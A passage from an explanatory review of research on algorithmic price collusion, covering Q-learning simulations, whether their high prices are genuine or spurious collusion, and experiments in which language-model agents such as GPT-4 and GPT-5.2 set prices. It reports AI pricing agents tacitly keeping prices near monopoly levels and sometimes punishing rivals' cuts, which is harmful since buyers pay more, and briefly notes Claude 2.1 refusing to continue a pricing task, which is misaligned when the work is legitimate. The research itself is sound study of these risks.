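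In the controls, the profit gain rose slightly again when δ fell below 0.35, which the theory of tacit collusion does not predict. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a lower δ also gives new information more weight in the table, which can disrupt learning while the programs are still experimenting a lot. If so, changing δ affects how well the programs learn as well as how much they value future profits. Later work, including *Artificial Collusion*, disputes that such simulations show collusion.

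### More firms, noisier markets and the problem of time

The result does not depend on the exact market. The table gives the average profit gain when Calvano and colleagues changed one feature of the market and kept the learning settings fixed.

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms (baseline) | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with half the other's cost | 76% |
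| Two firms, small random shocks to demand | 80% |
| Two firms, larger random shocks to demand | 70% |
| Two firms, 100 possible prices | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | under 60% |

Some of the decline with more firms may come from poorer learning. With four firms, the table has more than 750,000 cells, but the programs experimented no more than before. When the researchers gave three firms more time to experiment, the gain rose to nearly 75%. Random entry and exit were the most disruptive. Fewer than a tenth of those sessions reached a Nash equilibrium, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

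Learning time is a harder obstacle to applying these results to real shops. If each round lasted five minutes, 850,000 rounds would take about eight years. Profits start to rise well before the programs settle, but a firm would still face years of partly random prices. Firms would presumably train their programs in a simulated market first, as the makers of Go programs do. However, skill at Go carries over from one opponent to the next, while collusion requires two programs to have learned matching habits.

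Calvano and colleagues paired pricing programs that had trained with different partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken. Separately trained programs would therefore not collude from the first day, but they would learn to do so faster than untrained ones. All of these programs used the same learning method, and the researchers caution that coordination may be harder between programs of different kinds.

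### Taking turns, and seeing only part of the market

Rival firms rarely change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore had two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices, so each price lasts two rounds and the rival can respond to it. The products are identical, the cheaper seller gets every customer, and production costs nothing. Total demand is 1 minus the lowest price, so a monopoly would charge 0.5. Each program considers only its rival's current price, which makes its Q-table far smaller, with 49 cells for seven possible prices.

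The update rule needs a small change. The new estimate of a price's value is this round's profit, plus δ times the next round's profit, plus δ² times the best value available when the program can change its price again. In the next round, the rival has replied but the program's own price still stands. Punishment doesn't require a longer memory, because a program can detect an undercut from the rival's current price.

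When the programs had few prices to choose from, they often reached equilibria that they sustained by rewarding high prices and punishing cuts. With a finer set of prices, they more often fell into Edgeworth cycles, in which sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price and the process starts again. Petrol prices in many places move like this. Klein found that these cycles keep the average price above the competitive level, although they are generally not an equilibrium. Klein also uses a cautious benchmark. Because pricing at cost is not the best policy for sellers who take turns, Klein compares profits with those from the most competitive cycle possible in theory, which are about half the monopoly profit.

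The result supports Calvano and colleagues' central point, since programs still learned to reward and punish when the timing was different. But it weakens the case for calling every such outcome an AI-shifted equilibrium, because a program caught in a cycle could usually earn more by changing its strategy, so its owner might eventually replace it.

The original experiment also assumed that each firm sees every past price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, using a model from Green and Porter (1984). According to *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, a later working paper, the programs in this version choose how much to produce, and demand is uncertain. A low market price could mean either that the rival has produced more than usual or that customers are buying less.

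Q-learning programs still learned to collude when they could not see everything their rivals did. A low price, whatever its cause, set off a price war that was harsh at first and then faded. Buyers in such a market would therefore sometimes get low prices when demand was weak, even if no firm had tried to undercut the others. The journal version, *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (2021), adds the condition that the programs must have enough time to finish learning. The result addresses the worry that collusion in the first experiment depended on full information about rivals, but it doesn't settle how long learning takes.

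### Programs compared with people

Tacit collusion is frequent in laboratory markets with two human sellers. A survey cited by Calvano and colleagues found it rare with three sellers and almost absent with four, although in some later experiments groups of three or four people colluded about as much as the programs did. The laboratory markets differ from the simulated one, so comparing profit gains between them is risky.

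Werner (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and programs in the same market. Sixty computerised customers each bought one unit from the cheapest seller if the price was 4 or less. Production cost nothing, and sellers chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. The competitive price was 1 and the monopoly price was 4. The 313 participants played online for money in three games of 25, 17 and 11 rounds, changing partners between games. Each round had a 5% chance of being the last, to match the programs' discount factor (δ) of 0.95. Participants knew which of their competitors were programs but not how the programs worked.

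Before meeting people, the programs trained against copies of themselves, and they did no further learning afterwards. Werner ran the same grid of settings as Calvano and colleagues and chose the programs that best combined high profits with being hard to exploit, on the reasoning that a firm would choose the same way. These are the average market prices, with the three games pooled wherever people took part:

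| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.61 |
| One person, one program | 2.48 |
| Two programs | 3.98 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

In markets with two sellers, profits were higher when programs replaced both people. Total profits in this market rise in proportion to the price, so two people got about 54% of the way from competitive to monopoly profits, and two programs got about 99% of the way. Replacing only one of the two people made no significant difference.

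The evidence for three sellers is much weaker. Three programs charged more than three people did in the first two games, but by the third the people had reached about 2.1 and the difference was no longer significant. Averaged over all the settings in the grid, not just the best one, three programs charged 1.57, less than the experienced people did. With two sellers, the same average was 3.51, still well above what people charged. The participants also played only 53 rounds in all, while every program had trained for at least 100,000.

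The market is simple enough that Werner could also read the strategy the selected programs had learned. If all sellers charged 4 in the last round, the program charges 4 again. If anyone undercuts, it drops to 1, and once everyone has charged 1 it goes back to 4, so the punishment lasts a single round. This rule, known as win-stay lose-shift, had already appeared in evolutionary simulations of the prisoner's dilemma.

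That forgiveness can be exploited when there are three sellers. A person facing two such programs can charge 3 when they charge 4, taking all 60 customers and earning 180, then charge 1 alongside them and earn 20. Repeating this averages 100 per round, against 80 for keeping to the monopoly price. With only one program as a rival, the same trick averages 105, against 120 for keeping to the monopoly price. In the later games, average prices in the markets with one person and two programs did spike every other round. The selected strategy therefore worked well against its training partners but was vulnerable to a rival that plays differently. Calvano and colleagues' test would miss this weakness because it checks only whether a program could do better against the partner it trained with.

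The results are also relevant to whether firms would adopt such software. In Werner's two-seller market, the first firm to automate neither gained nor lost much, and both gained once the other followed. With three sellers, prices were lowest when only one used a program, although the difference from a market of three human sellers was only weakly significant (p = 0.07). The first firm to automate in that market could lose money unless a second did the same.

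## Do the algorithms collude, or fail to learn to compete?

Two programs that both keep charging 1.78 may do so for different reasons. Each may have learned that its rival will respond to a price cut, making undercutting unprofitable. Economists call this genuine collusion, because rewards and punishments sustain the high price. In spurious collusion, the programs have merely failed to discover that they could earn more by charging less. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises this distinction. Calvano and colleagues believed that their programs had learned genuine collusion. Other researchers have since argued that the programs were making a mistake, that no sensible firm would use them, or both.

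### How two programs can make the same mistake

In a simpler version of the earlier example, the two firms can charge only the competitive price of 1.47 or the monopoly price of 1.93. Each firm uses a simpler form of Q-learning that keeps no record of past prices and ignores future profits, so its table holds only two numbers, the estimated profit from each price. As before, each new profit counts for 15% of the updated estimate.

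While both programs experiment, each faces a rival that charges 1.47 in half the rounds and 1.93 in the other half. Charging 1.47 earns 0.223 or 0.368, depending on the rival's price, for an average of 0.295. Charging 1.93 earns 0.118 or 0.337, for an average of 0.228. If both programs stop experimenting at the same moment with exactly these estimates, both charge 1.47 because its estimate is higher. Each then earns only 0.223 per round, so its estimate for 1.47 falls. After 17 rounds that estimate is 0.2275, below the 0.2277 for 1.93. Both programs switch to 1.93 in the next round, earn 0.337 and stay at that price permanently.

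The programs have no memory, so neither can threaten to retaliate if the other cuts its price. Each could earn 0.368 by going back to 1.47 while its rival stays at 1.93, but its estimate for 1.47 comes from rounds in which the rival also charged 1.47. It would have to try 1.47 ten times against a rival at 1.93 before that estimate overtook its estimate for 1.93, and a program that has stopped experimenting never does this.

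The mistake also depends on timing. If one program moves its estimates by 10% instead of 15%, the two programs try the higher price in different rounds. Each earns 0.118 at that price and gives it up, so the market price stays at 1.47.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this kind of mechanism spontaneous coupling. In Banerjee's summary, the learning algorithms become statistically linked in a way that supports high prices. The link arises when the algorithms rarely experiment, so their estimates go uncorrected for a long time. Because each algorithm's profit depends on both prices, the two tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. They come to act alike and alternate between high and low prices for random lengths of time. *Learning to Charge More* extends the analysis to Q-learning with any number of firms and gives a lower bound on the probability that high prices emerge. Once experimentation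 ends, the firms' prices stay fixed.

One remedy is to learn from forgone profits. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes studied programs that update the estimates for all their prices after every round, using what each price would have earned against the rival's actual price. In the example, 1.47 earns more than 1.93 whatever the rival charges, so its estimate would never fall below the estimate for 1.93, and both programs would stay at 1.47. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026), Asker and colleagues found that this learning drives prices to the competitive level, at least for programs that maximize only the current round's profit. However, the program needs enough information about demand to estimate sales at prices it did not charge.

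More experimentation can also help. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites research in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude at all. *Artificial Collusion* reports that *Collusion by Mistake* (2024), by Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov, found that greater sophistication led programs to defect to competitive prices. If so, high prices that result from failing to learn to compete should become rarer as pricing software improves, but better software might make genuine collusion easier.

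### Programs that ignore their rivals

Some pricing programs do not look at rivals' prices, so they cannot punish a rival. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) simulated bandit algorithms of this kind, which try out prices and gradually favour those that have earned the most. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that these algorithms still reached prices above the competitive level. Dolgopolov similarly showed that Q-learning programs without memory can settle on outcomes that are not Nash equilibria in a prisoner's dilemma.

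*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) uses a market with two sellers to show how ignorance of rivals can raise prices. The sellers have no production costs, and each one's sales equal 2.5, minus its own price, plus 0.4 times its rival's price, plus random noise. The competitive price is 1.56, and a single owner of both firms would charge 2.08. An "oblivious" seller estimates demand from only its own prices and sales.

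If the two sellers' prices happen to rise and fall together, raising the price by 1 appears to reduce a seller's sales by only 0.6, because the rival's increase adds back 0.4. A seller that relies on this estimate charges 2.5 / (2 × 0.6) = 2.08, the monopoly price. If the prices move independently, each seller measures the full loss of 1 in sales, and both end up charging 1.56. So the price level depends on how closely the sellers' experiments happen to match.

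Wu and Zeevi ran this market for 10,000 rounds several times with identical settings. One run ended near the competitive price, another near the monopoly price and a third in between. They prove that when oblivious sellers experiment less over time, prices can settle at many levels, depending on chance. They also prove that if the sellers keep experimenting, prices converge to the competitive level, though the experimenting costs them revenue.

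Such an outcome is hard to sustain if sellers can choose their programs. Wu and Zeevi argue that a seller that experiments more than its rival learns more, which pushes both towards constant experimentation. A seller that includes its rival's price in its model then earns more than one that doesn't, whatever the rival does. The only equilibrium is for each to include the other's price, which makes the market competitive. This weakens the suggestion, which they trace to earlier work, that firms might profit from deliberately ignoring their rivals.

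### Whether the programs really punish price cuts

Learning errors can explain high prices among programs that have no memory, but the programs in the original experiment remembered the previous round and lowered their prices after a rival's cut. Calvano and his co-authors replied to their critics in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023). They accept that some high prices are spurious, for example when programs start with overly optimistic estimates. They still classify the prices in their own experiment as genuine collusion, citing the forced price cuts and the tests with lower discount factors.

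Epivent and Lambin used the same market but forced one program to raise its price instead of cutting it. A price war followed, just as it does after a cut. This does not rule out collusion, because responding to any departure from the usual prices can be reasonable and can be part of an equilibrium. But no documented human cartel has behaved this way. When they moved the range of available prices below the competitive level, the programs also responded to increases towards the competitive price with a price war.

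Another objection is that a forced price cut can set off what looks like a punishment even when the programs are not in equilibrium. *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, gives an example with the same two prices of 1.47 and 1.93. Firm 2 normally charges 1.93 and drops to 1.47 only when firm 1 has just undercut it. Firm 1 also normally charges 1.93, but after undercutting firm 2 it charges 1.47 for a second round. If a researcher forces firm 1 to cut its price, both firms charge 1.47 in the next round and then return to 1.93. The cut is unprofitable for any discount factor above about 0.27. However, firm 1 never responds to cuts by firm 2, so firm 2 could charge 1.47 forever and earn 0.368 per round instead of 0.337. Forcing a cut on firm 2 as well would have exposed the problem. The example shows that testing only one firm can miss such a problem, but it is not evidence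 that the programs in the original experiment behaved this way.

Den Boer and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of Q-learning programs restricted to these two prices to measure how often they reach a collusive equilibrium. With so few prices, they could identify every equilibrium. In 41% of the runs, both programs learned the win-stay lose-shift rule, which punishes a price cut for one round. In about 2% both learned the grim trigger, in nearly 4% both always charged 1.47, and the remaining 53% did not reach an equilibrium. Yet both programs ended up charging 1.93 about 75% of the time, so many of the high prices were not sustained by a collusive equilibrium. More experimentation raised the share of collusive equilibria only to 55%. However, *Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2023) proves that two Q-learning programs with a one-round memory can learn to cooperate.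 The simulations probably contain some high prices that are sustained by a collusive equilibrium and some that are not.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the original experiment, with its 15 prices, on 1,024 pairs of programs. The price averaged about 1.78, which is 67% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. They confirmed that the rival responds to a one-round price cut and that the cut is unprofitable in 92% of pairs. Then they switched off learning and looked for signs of a punishment strategy.

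The programs remember only the last pair of prices, so once learning stops, each of the 225 possible pairs always leads to one particular next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 markets, every starting pair eventually led to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. In those markets, the programs would return to their usual prices after any disturbance, including a price increase. Calvano and colleagues had found a similar pattern and took it as a sign that their programs could restore cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso note that even tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, although trained programs did so more often and much faster.

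In a separate test, each program faced a rival that played the grim trigger, starting from a high price. The programs could have kept the high price, but 77% undercut the rival within four rounds. When the researchers paired programs that had learned in the same way but in different runs, the index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, which corresponds to a price of about 1.53.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable way to play against each program's frozen strategy, which would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. Undercutting once and then going back to the old strategy is unprofitable, but a program that planned several steps ahead could earn more. On this evidence, most pairs are not in equilibrium, and the high price lasts because neither program tries the more profitable moves.

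This is hard to reconcile with the original finding that imperfect play cost the programs only 0.2% of their potential profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation considered only a single improved step. But Calvano and colleagues describe comparing each strategy with the best reply to the rival's final strategy, which should include longer plans. The training also differed, because the new study stopped after two million rounds and regularly restarted from random prices, while the original continued until the strategies had settled. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used the original stopping rule, the potential gain fell to 10.4%, but they tested only five pairs this way.

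### Whether a firm would use such a program

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue in the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in *Management Science* in 2026 that a firm might have no reason to install Q-learning programs, even if the programs can learn to collude. They object that collusion takes too long to learn and that both firms must use the same algorithm, learning settings and list of possible prices, and start at the same moment. They think this much synchronisation suggests that the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement.

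In the 2022 working paper's simulations, which use a discount factor of 0.95, everything a firm earns after round 165 adds less than 0.1% to the total value of its profits. Yet the programs need at least 400,000 rounds to settle, and during the first 165 they choose their prices almost entirely at random. Random pricing earns 0.28 per round, compared with 0.223 under competition, because most of the available prices are above the competitive price of 1.47. If the available prices were spread evenly around 1.47, random pricing would earn only 0.17.

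The figure of 165 rounds depends on the discount factor, and 0.95 is very low for a firm that changes its prices often. At an annual interest rate of 3.7%, a firm that reprices daily has a discount factor of about 0.9999, so later profits matter much more. But den Boer and colleagues found that as the discount factor approaches 1, the share of two-price Q-learning runs that end in a collusive equilibrium falls towards zero, even though a more patient firm benefits more from collusion.

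They also let Q-learning compete with Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm. The table shows the firm's profit gain with a discount factor of 0.9999, counting the profits made during learning.

| Firm's program | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival uses. Both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning, but each has a reason to switch, as in the prisoner's dilemma. So two programs' strategies may be in equilibrium with each other even though the firms' choice of programs is not. However, the Q-learning programs in this test were still choosing most of their prices at random, so the result shows that learning on real customers is expensive but is weaker evidence about a firm that trains its program in a simulation first. Den Boer and colleagues doubt that such training would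 work, because a program can learn how customers respond to prices only from actual customers.

A faster algorithm would address part of this criticism. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, replaced the table with neural networks, using a method called soft actor-critic. One network estimates the value of each price and another chooses one. After seeing the result of one price, the program adjusts its estimates for similar prices too. It needs about 50,000 rounds instead of several hundred thousand, which is still about six years if each round lasts an hour.

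The collusion that Frick found is weaker than its speed suggests. The average profit gain was about 30%, less than the 40% that programs would get by pricing at random in this setup. Frick also tested whether programs could profit by undercutting their rivals for one round, and the cut was unprofitable in 36% of cases. The share had been 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive, so an unprofitable cut is not enough to show collusion. In the pairs where the cut was unprofitable at the end, the rival did respond with a brief punishment before prices recovered. Most of the profitable cuts gained hundredths of a percent or less. But Frick tested mainly one-round cuts, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learning pairs could make such cuts unprofitable and still be open to better-planned deviations. Frick also tried another neural-network method, which reached a profit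 gain above 80% in about 5,000 rounds. Its programs charged high prices whatever their rivals did, so this was spurious collusion.

Frick accepts that firms may not choose such algorithms and describes this choice as an earlier stage of the game. The study is about what happens once both firms have committed to learning programs.

The need for both firms to choose the same program is less of an obstacle when the designers want them to collude. Meylahn and den Boer (2022), in *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly*, constructed an algorithm for this purpose. If two firms independently adopt it, prices converge to the level that maximises their joint revenue if that is profitable for both, and otherwise to a competitive equilibrium. If the rival instead uses another strategy, from a certain class, the algorithm learns the best response to the rival's eventual price. A firm therefore risks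 less by adopting it than by adopting Q-learning, which Exp3 can exploit. The proof does not require the firms to know how demand depends on price. Meylahn and den Boer conclude that algorithmic collusion is a real threat, especially where firms share demand information or may use the same pricing algorithm. Fault is clearer here because the people who wrote the program intended it to raise prices. *Artificial Collusion* likewise tells competition agencies to look out for software that carries out a cartel agreement or is coded with collusive intent.

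### What depends on the answer

If the programs are in equilibrium, the high price can last until someone outside the market intervenes. This case best fits an AI-shifted equilibrium. If the high price is a mistake, at least one firm has a reason to switch to a more profitable program.

In the earlier example, one firm can end the mistake alone. Suppose both firms charge 1.93, and firm 1 installs a program that learns from forgone profits and so switches to 1.47. Firm 2 now earns only 0.118 per round at 1.93. After five rounds, its estimate for 1.93 falls below its estimate for 1.47, so it cuts its price as well, and the market is competitive again.

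However, firm 1 then earns 0.223 per round, down from 0.337. An owner who looks further ahead would do better with a program that undercuts only every third round. Firm 2's estimate for 1.93 then never falls below 0.25, so it keeps charging that price, and firm 1 earns 0.348 on average. Like the optimiser that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe, firm 1 benefits from how slowly its rival learns. A firm with a better program can therefore undo a shared mistake, but it may earn more by leaving most of the mistake in place.

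The remedies differ too, although in both cases buyers pay the same high price until a firm or regulator changes something. If high prices come from mistakes, a rule that programs must keep experimenting, or learn from the profits they would have made at other prices, should bring them down. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso add that a new competitor or a change of partners would break up the learned pattern, although it could form again after tens of thousands more rounds. A rule about learning would do less against real collusion, because a program that correctly predicts its rival's punishment already has a good reason not to cut its price.

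## Experiments with language-model sellers

Den Boer and colleagues doubted that a firm would accept hundreds of thousands of rounds of partly random prices while its program learned. A large language model weakens that objection because it is already trained on a vast amount of text and can suggest a price from a written description of the business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran each simulated market for 300 rounds. At five minutes per round, that takes about a day, compared with about eight years for an average session in Calvano and colleagues' experiment.

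### Two sellers that use GPT-4

Fish and colleagues kept the logit market of the earlier example, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93, but replaced Q-learning with OpenAI's GPT-4. In each round, each firm's language-model agent received a prompt with its production cost, the most any customer would pay, and both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from the last 100 rounds. GPT-4 keeps no memory between calls, so the prompt also included the plans and insights the agent had written in the previous round. The agents could not exchange messages, and the researchers did not tell them how demand worked or that the rival was a program. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation.

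The researchers chose GPT-4 after testing five models, each as the only seller in a market. Only GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs. Anthropic's Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case because its advice might take advantage of consumers. In a later test, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every round.

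In the two-seller market, Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the opening instructions. Both told the agent to make maximising long-run profit its top priority and to explore different strategies. One version, called the profit prompt here, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the sales prompt, encouraged risky experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

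The researchers ran 21 markets with each prompt and measured the last 50 rounds. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the sales prompt, prices averaged 1.69 and the profit gain was about 55%. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the two firms' combined profits came close to the monopoly level. The extra information in the sales prompt does not explain the difference, because when the researchers asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor typically sells more, agents with either prompt answered yes in all 20 trials.

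A merchant could write either prompt without intending to soften competition. Asking the model would not reveal the risk, because when the researchers asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. Merchants therefore bear little fault, even though buyers pay much more under one wording than under the other.

When one seller used the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt, both still charged prices above the competitive level. The seller with the sales prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. The seller with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself.

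Fish and colleagues also told agents to prefer profit sooner rather than later. The Q-learning programs had colluded less when they put less weight on the future, but the language-model agents charged 1.69 on average, the same as with the sales prompt alone. Their plans also mentioned price wars more often. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the model consider it more. But the instruction gave no discount rate, so even a very patient seller could have followed it.

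In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment under the profit prompt with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original runs. Prices averaged 1.79 over 21 runs. The profit gain averaged 43%, with a median of about 60%. So the result persisted with a more capable model, though profits were lower than the near-monopoly profits GPT-4 earned under the same prompt.

### Fear of price wars, in words and in prices

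Researchers can read a Q-learning program's strategy from a table, but a language model has no such table, so Fish and colleagues examined the plans their agents wrote. They split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were about avoiding one, and about 60% of those 221 came from agents with the profit prompt.

To test whether such notes affect prices, the researchers rewound each run to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence warning against a price war, erased its insights and had it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average over 3,024 trials. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. What the agents write therefore influences what they charge. But 0.039 is less than a tenth of the distance between the competitive and the monopoly price, so concern about price wars, as expressed in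 these sentences, explains only part of the result. Nobody knows where in GPT-4's training these warnings come from. Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that models pick up such behaviour from public documents about antitrust. If so, each new case or academic paper could make the problem slightly worse.

Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the agents' prices. When the rival's price was 0.10 lower in one round, an agent with the profit prompt charged about 0.01 less in the next, and an agent with the sales prompt about 0.002 less. They interpret this as a pattern of reward and punishment that was stronger in the markets with higher prices.

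However, prices can move together without any punishment. In the worked duopoly, the best reply for a single round falls from 1.66 to 1.47 when the rival's price falls from 1.93 to 1.47. A seller that considers only the current round would therefore cut its price by about 0.4 for every 1 that its rival cuts. Tran and Yu (2026) make this objection in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and support it with an experiment. They told gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to consider only current profit, and its prices showed the same kind of link to the rival's last price.

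Tran and Yu instead copied a running market and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, usually by 10%. The original and the copy used the same random draws, so any later difference between them came from the cut, apart from some noise in the computation. They then compared the rival's response with that of a seller that maximises only current profit. Of nine pricing agents that were instructed but not trained, only GPT-5.2 responded more strongly than that seller and made cutting prices unprofitable. It matched the full cut, while a seller maximising only current profit would have matched 37% of it. Agents built on open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but did not retaliate.

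Many of the other agents were probably following habits tied to particular numbers. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices and costs by ten, which should not affect a seller's behavior, the price level relative to the benchmarks changed in six of seven cases.

GPT-5.2's tendency to punish did not reliably produce high prices. Only two of eight sessions with the profit prompt reached prices near the monopoly level, and the average profit gain of 27% was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Fish and colleagues measured a higher gain of 43%, but the GPT-5.2 sessions were shorter, and in two of them prices were still falling after 100 rounds. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, so it is unclear whether its near-monopoly profits depended on a threat it would have carried out.

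### Sellers that use different models

Competing shops may buy pricing tools from different vendors, and two matching programs may settle on the same price more easily than two different ones. Lee (2026) tested this in *Who Leads and Who Collects* by putting four firms in the logit market, which gives a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. A firm that undercuts to 1.50 while the others charge 2.05 raises its profit for the round from 0.20 to 0.34, so high prices should be harder to maintain than with two sellers.

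Lee used the cheapest models from four providers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning off or at its minimum, and gave them a shortened form of the profit prompt. Lee tested eleven markets: four with a single model, six with two models running two firms each, and one with all four models. Each market ran 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows the last 50 rounds for eight of the markets. "Settled" means that a price changed in at most five of those rounds.

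| Firms in the market | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 of 20 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 of 20 |
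| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The GPT markets show why profit alone is a poor measure of competition. Their profit gain was negative, but in most runs this was because prices were so high that buyers left the market. Consumers were worse off than under a monopoly. Having two GPT firms out of four was also enough to keep most markets from settling, whichever model the other two used.

Much of the difference between models came from their opening prices. Gemini firms always opened at 3.00 and Claude firms at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before mostly levelling off. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, however, prices stayed at 3.00 throughout, and each firm earned less than half its competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Identical copies of a model can therefore arrive at the same price without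 any strategy, because they all start with the same number.

Markets that included Gemini tended to settle at higher prices than those that did not, but the market with one firm of each model was nearly competitive. The best-supported effect of mixing is the difference between that market and the average single-model market. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, no mixture of two models differed reliably from the single-model markets for those models. According to Tran and Yu, Keppo and colleagues also found, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), that language-model agents collude less when they differ. Variety among vendors may therefore help buyers, but Lee's markets with two Gemini and two Claude firms show that it does not always do so.

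When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini kept the price up but DeepSeek gained more profit. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and had a profit gain of 0.59, while DeepSeek charged 1.79 and had a profit gain of 0.87. Economists have long described such price leadership among human firms, in which one firm sets a high price and followers sell more by charging slightly less. An authority that looked for the firm with the largest gain would identify DeepSeek, which had never raised its price.

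DeepSeek kept its advantage because Gemini rarely responded to being undercut. After round 30, Gemini firms lowered their price in the round after a rival undercut them only 22% of the time, and Claude firms 18%. This makes it doubtful that the settled prices were an equilibrium, since a firm that can undercut without a response has a reason to undercut further. Lee did not force any firm to make a large price cut, which might have drawn a stronger response. The ranking of models will also soon be out of date, since Lee used one prompt and only the cheapest version of each model.

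### How a seller connects the model to its market

The same model can behave differently depending on the information it receives and how often a seller consults it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied this in a more competitive market, where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, so the competitive price is close to cost.

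In one arrangement, modelled on that of Fish and colleagues, the agent sees the full recent history, including the rival's prices, and sets one price every round. Two such agents kept prices high even though the products were identical. In the main alternative, the seller consults the model only once every 25 rounds, which a seller might choose because it needs far fewer calls to the model. The model reads a summary of past results and assigns a probability to each possible price, and the seller's software draws prices at random from those probabilities. Two agents of this kind moved towards the competitive price. When a high price failed to bring in profit, the agent shifted its probabilities towards lower prices, and the summary made it harder for the pair to settle into a high-price routine.

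Bichler and colleagues also asked whether a firm would want such an agent. They paired the language-model agents with standard learning programs, some of which needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to reach competitive prices when they played one another. Under both arrangements, the language-model agents adapted faster and earned more than the programs. In the arrangement with random draws, they earned more by undercutting rivals that still charged too much. The advantage largely disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to work out what every other price would have earned. Den Boer's doubt about adoption therefore applies less to language models than to Q-learning, at least where rivals learn slowly. However, each call to a language model costs more than one step of a standard program, so the extra earnings have to cover that expense.

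When the two agents received different information, prices sometimes never settled. One agent saw its rival's prices and kept its own price high, while the other saw only its own results and learned to charge somewhat less. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers, then returned to the highest price available. Both agents' prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest" and stress that such patterns need not be equilibria. It resembles the Edgeworth cycles that Klein found among Q-learning programs.

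### Training a model to punish price cuts

Firms may also train a language model on their own market instead of using it unmodified. Tran and Yu did this with small open models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, using reinforcement learning that credited each price with profits from its own round and later rounds. Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price and earned only 13% of the competitive profit.

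The model's pricing depended on its training partner. Against a copy of itself, it learned to charge about 0.50 above its cost of 1, close to the competitive price, and ignored its rival. Against a program that always copied the model's last price, it learned to keep its price high. When Tran and Yu then paired this second model with itself, both copies charged 2.00 and earned 0.33 per round, 1.5 times the competitive profit. Neither copy responded when the other cut its price, because training had taught the model to expect retaliation but not to retaliate. A cut to 1.80 raised a copy's profit to 0.42 for that round, with no loss afterwards.

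The third partner was a cheater that cut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half the rounds, and only a costly price war would make it stop for ten rounds. The model learned to match the cheater's cuts. Two copies of this version also charged 2.00 and earned almost the same profit as the previous pair, but each would now match a price cut by the other. If one copy cuts its price to 1.80 for a round, it gains about 0.09. In the next round it returns to 2.00 while its rival drops to 1.80, and it loses about 0.10. An observer who saw only prices and profits could not have distinguished this pair from the one that never retaliated.

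The enforcement was weak. It appeared in only four of nine training runs, and only narrowly in two of those. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable because the copies charged more than the monopoly price, so a small cut did them little harm even when both made it.

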